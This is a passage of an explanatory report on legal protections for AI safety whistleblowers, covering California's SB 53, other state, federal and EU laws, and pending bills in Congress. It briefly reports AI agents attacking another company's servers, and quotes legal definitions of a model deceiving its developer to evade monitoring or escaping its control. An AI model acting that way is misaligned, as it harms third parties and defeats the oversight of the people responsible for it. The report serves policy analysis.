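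AIWI replies that a reporting policy contains procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. This is convincing, because telling the public who investigates complaints does not help a competitor build a model. The companies have a much stronger case for keeping model architecture secret, but architecture can also matter to safety. Korbak and Mikita Balesni had argued inside OpenAI against designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could not describe the design to METR.

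Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the outside investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

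Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's four new assessors can read Slack, the messaging system employees use. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Developers also choose their evaluators, who may fear losing access if they are too critical. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to having inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks, but banks do not choose their inspectors. Money is less of a problem for METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

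At Anthropic, the imagined researcher who found the skipped test could tell METR, which may publish findings on the company's practices. At OpenAI, her report would fall outside the main tasks of the four assessments, because, as thezvi points out, none of them covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. If either company then dismissed her, an evaluator might be able to publicise her concern but could not get her job back for her.

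## Whistleblower law for AI safety researchers

A court can order a company to reinstate a researcher it has dismissed, but only if a law protected her for saying what she said to the person she told. The main American law written for AI safety staff is the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It gives them a stronger claim than most private-sector employees have if they report certain dangers to certain people, but it doesn't cover reports to the press or the public.

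### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. xAI has probably become large since, because SpaceX bought it that February. Anthropic and Google have released much more powerful models since then and are probably frontier developers too.

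Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, but only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property
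- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

LawAI points out that this definition could be broad or narrow. A court might count everyone who works on information security, since they all help to protect the weights, or only a safety team, or only the members of that team who work on catastrophic risks. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitoring models at OpenAI, would have a good claim to be covered, while the claim would be weaker for an engineer who trains models and worries about them in private, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

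The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
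- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

The law does not specify how probable a "material" risk must be. A one percent chance of 10,000 deaths might qualify, but the near-certain death of 49 people would not. LawAI adds that a model could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents without any single incident reaching the threshold. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. Ryan Beiermeister's objection to erotica at OpenAI would have fallen outside the definition even if her job had made her a covered employee.

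An employee can report a breach of SB 53's other rules without estimating deaths. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A researcher who knows her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework can therefore report a breach of law, which is usually easier to establish than a future catastrophe.

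### Permitted recipients and the anonymous channel

SB 53 protects covered employees who take a concern to one of four recipients:

1. California's Attorney General
2. a federal authority
3. a person with authority over the employee, such as a manager
4. another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Journalists, social media users and outside evaluators are not on the list. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, and does not define "federal authority", which may not include a member of Congress.

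An employee's report to the Attorney General is unlikely to become public, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the reports each year.

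Officials may also be unable to act on a report. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A researcher could report a danger and keep her job, but the company could still release the model.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the developer must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. This gives the board information that managers might otherwise withhold, although the developer could release a model before the board sees a report about it.

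SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, which is a stricter standard. According to LawAI, a company that works out who made a sincere but poorly supported report may therefore be able to punish that employee without breaking the law. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if few people can use the channel.

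### Proving retaliation

In many American retaliation cases, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext. SB 53, whose whistleblower section FindLaw reproduces from the state's Labor Code, requires more of the employer. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The report can be one reason among several.

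If the employee succeeds, the developer must show that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It must meet the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, so she wins if the court thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the developer would have dismissed her anyway.

California's general whistleblower law uses the same test. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court applied it to the case of Wallen Lawson, a salesman for the paint company PPG. Lawson said his manager had told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy them back from a shop. Lawson reported this, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor sales. The court ruled that he did not have to prove that the sales figures were a pretext.

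SB 53 also lets an employee ask a court for an injunction before the case is decided. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether the dismissal will deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. It could presumably put her back on the payroll within weeks, which an ordinary lawsuit cannot do. The company might still keep her away from the models she was worried about, and it can still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

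An employee who wins her case can recover her lawyers' fees. The state can also fine a company for retaliation, but LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. A $10,000 fine would be negligible for a large developer. Damages could cost it more, particularly if the employee lost valuable equity. SB 53 does not ban arbitration clauses, so a private arbitrator might hear her claim for damages.

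### General laws that may fill the gap

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. They can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a public body holding an inquiry. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of such a report, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

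Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, which is a serious limit for AI researchers. The whistleblower section of SB 53 has no such exception. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. This immunity does not cover a post on social media or a warning about something legal.

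Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code protect political activity by barring employers from adopting policies that control their employees' politics or using the threat of dismissal to influence them. In 1979 the California Supreme Court ruled that "political activity" includes promoting a cause as well as a candidate. Jasmine Wang's signature on a letter asking the US government to support slower AI development could count, and so could a post urging people to support an AI safety bill. The law was passed decades after Edward Ross lost his chair in economics at Stanford, having campaigned for a presidential candidate. To use it, an employee has to link her dismissal to her politics, and if she was dismissed over a post, the company can reply that it objected to the secrets the post contained.

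Federal law protects employees who act together over working conditions. The SpaceX letter-writers tried to use this protection, but it does not cover supervisors and is poorly suited to safety warnings. In 1953 the US Supreme Court allowed a broadcaster to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its television programmes but did not mention their pay dispute. On the same reasoning, researchers who publicly call their employer's model dangerous may get no protection unless they connect the danger to their own working conditions. They would be better protected if they jointly objected to a rule that exposes them to discipline for talking to evaluators.

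A 2011 rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding reports to its staff about possible breaches of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private as well as listed companies, and in 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage business $18 million for breaking it. That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's old exit agreements. But the rule only protects communication with the SEC and does not let an employee describe the same facts to a newspaper.

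The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 goes further for staff of publicly traded companies. It protects employees from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and bars employers from forcing retaliation claims into arbitration. Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares to the public in 2026. If either overstated its safety testing to investors, an employee punished for reporting this might have a federal claim even though no federal law required the tests.

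### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law covers more people and dangers than California's. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a danger to one person can be enough. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and the state legislature, but they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, was due to take effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section, so a researcher there would rely on the general law, which does not protect reports to the press.

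The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures. Since August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and forbids work-related retaliation against their relatives. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and can report it inside the company or directly to an authority.

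The whistleblower can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to work. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. The directive also protects her from liability for revealing trade secrets if she reasonably thought this was necessary to expose the breach.

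The EU Whistleblower Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries. A researcher in Paris could use it against an American developer that employed her there. A researcher in San Francisco could report the same breach to the EU's AI Office, which has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, but she would struggle to use European law to get her job back.

### The same warning to four audiences

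Suppose a researcher at a large AI developer in California finds that colleagues skipped a test for biological-weapons risk. Assessing such risks is her job, and the company had promised the test in its published framework. She tells her manager on Monday, the Attorney General on Tuesday and an outside evaluator on Wednesday. On Thursday she posts her warning on social media. A week later, the company dismisses her for breaching confidentiality.

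| Audience | Law that may apply | What she must prove | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53; section 1102.5 | She had reasonable cause to believe there was a breach or, under SB 53, a catastrophic danger; her report contributed to the dismissal | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway |
| Attorney General | SB 53; section 1102.5 | The same, including that the company knew or suspected she had reported | The same |
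| Outside evaluator | Mainly her contract | The company had made a binding promise not to dismiss her for such a conversation | Nothing, unless she proves the promise |
| Social media | Sections 1101 and 1102; federal labour law | She was dismissed for political activity, or for acting with colleagues over working conditions | That it had a lawful reason, if she makes a case under either law |

She has a strong claim based on her first two reports. The company can use the other two to argue that it would have dismissed any employee who revealed unpublished test results to an outsider or online. To meet the high standard of proof, it would need something like a clear rule and a record of dismissing others for similar disclosures. The defence would probably fail if the company had taken no action over an executive's indiscreet posts.

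If the researcher had stopped on Tuesday, the company would have had much less to use against her. SB 53 forbids the company to punish her for what she told her manager or the Attorney General, so it could not call those conversations a breach of confidentiality. The law therefore gives researchers a reason to keep their concerns within official channels, even if the officials cannot do much about them.

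OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang because they had mishandled sensitive information, which resembles the company's defence in this example. Under SB 53, talking to an evaluator would not by itself give them a claim. Balesni might have a claim based on the proposal he discussed with a senior executive, if the proposal disclosed a catastrophic danger and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could reply that he was recommending a design policy, which is ordinary professional advice.

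### How well whistleblower rights work

No retaliation claim under SB 53 is publicly known so far. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI relies on other California statutes. xAI dismissed him two weeks before the governor signed SB 53. The Attorney General's first report on employees' disclosures should give some idea of how many people use the law, but not of how many stay silent.

Older laws have a discouraging record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage, an investigation by OSHA, and 6.5 percent on appeal to administrative judges. Many lost because officials decided that the law did not cover them or what they had reported, and so never considered the employer's motive. Low win rates alone do not show that the law failed, since some complaints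 are weak and employees can also get money through settlements. But claims under SB 53 could also fail over coverage, because it leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee.

Decisions also take a long time. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that OSHA took an average of 279 days to close a whistleblower investigation, although the laws it enforces set limits of 30 to 90 days. The delay in David Lochridge's complaint against OceanGate, which OSHA had not begun work on after eight months, was therefore not unusual.

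The courts can be slower still. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where securities rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He said that colleagues on the trading side pressed him to write research that favoured their business. UBS dismissed him in 2012, after he complained to his supervisor. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that whistleblowers like him do not have to prove that their employer acted with retaliatory intent. In 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions were flawed.

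In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names were known, whether or not they sued, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. These are the employees' own accounts, and those who stayed anonymous may have done better. The study also covers only fraud, on which the law is much clearer than it is on a predicted AI catastrophe.

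Financial rewards made a difference in that study. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. An employee can sue for compensation after retaliation, but someone who expects to lose several million dollars in unvested equity may not want to rely on winning.

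### Objections to SB 53

LawAI's criticism of who SB 53 protects is strongest on contractors. Developers often hire outsiders to test models and try to make them misbehave, so some of the people best placed to notice a danger have no protection. LawAI does see an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, because they are likely to understand the risk and make better-informed reports. That is a reason to exclude people without relevant expertise, such as salespeople, but not contractors who have tested the model.

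The catastrophe threshold has a similar defence. A number gives companies and courts a clearer standard than "dangerous", and keeps ordinary disputes about product quality out of the law. The Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted "targeted interventions" that balanced the technology's benefits against its risks. But an employee rarely knows whether an accident would hurt enough people to meet the threshold.

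Sayidali and colleagues prefer the standard that has protected US government employees for decades, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. They use OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as an example. An employee who had foreseen that a model might break into another company's servers could have described a specific danger, but might have had trouble showing that it would cause $1 billion in damage. A lower threshold would also do little harm as long as reports go only to managers and officials, because a mistaken report would waste some of an investigator's time without revealing any secret to the public.

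The exclusion of public disclosures is easier to defend. A post about a dangerous model could reveal trade secrets or how to make a weapon. Managers and officials can check a confidential report before deciding what to publish. But they may not act, and SB 53 gives employees no lawful next step if they don't. The European directive addresses this by letting employees go public as a last resort, after authorities have had a chance to act.

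### Bills in Congress

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove several of these limits. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. It would not pay rewards, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

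Under the AI whistleblower bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. Whistleblower Network News' *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability* reports that she could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and that no employment contract or mandatory arbitration clause could take these rights away. The bill would therefore help someone at a company such as SpaceX, which has required employees to accept arbitration.

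The bill had support from both parties but had not become law by early December 2026. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

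Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a defence bill still unfinished in mid-November and a Congress divided over military spending and Iran. If neither bill becomes law with the protections included before the new Congress meets in January 2027, senators will have to reintroduce the protections. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

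Other proposals could weaken California's law. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft included some whistleblower protections of its own. Obernolte and Trahan later split it into 11 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the most powerful models.

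Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than its own rules, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Congress had not passed either version.

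The wording matters to a researcher because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced all of SB 53, covered employees would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, unless the federal law contained an equivalent. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, and it protects reports of federal as well as state violations. A researcher could still report that her company had skipped a test required by federal law, but if the law did not require the test, she would again have to find some other breach before she could safely warn anyone.
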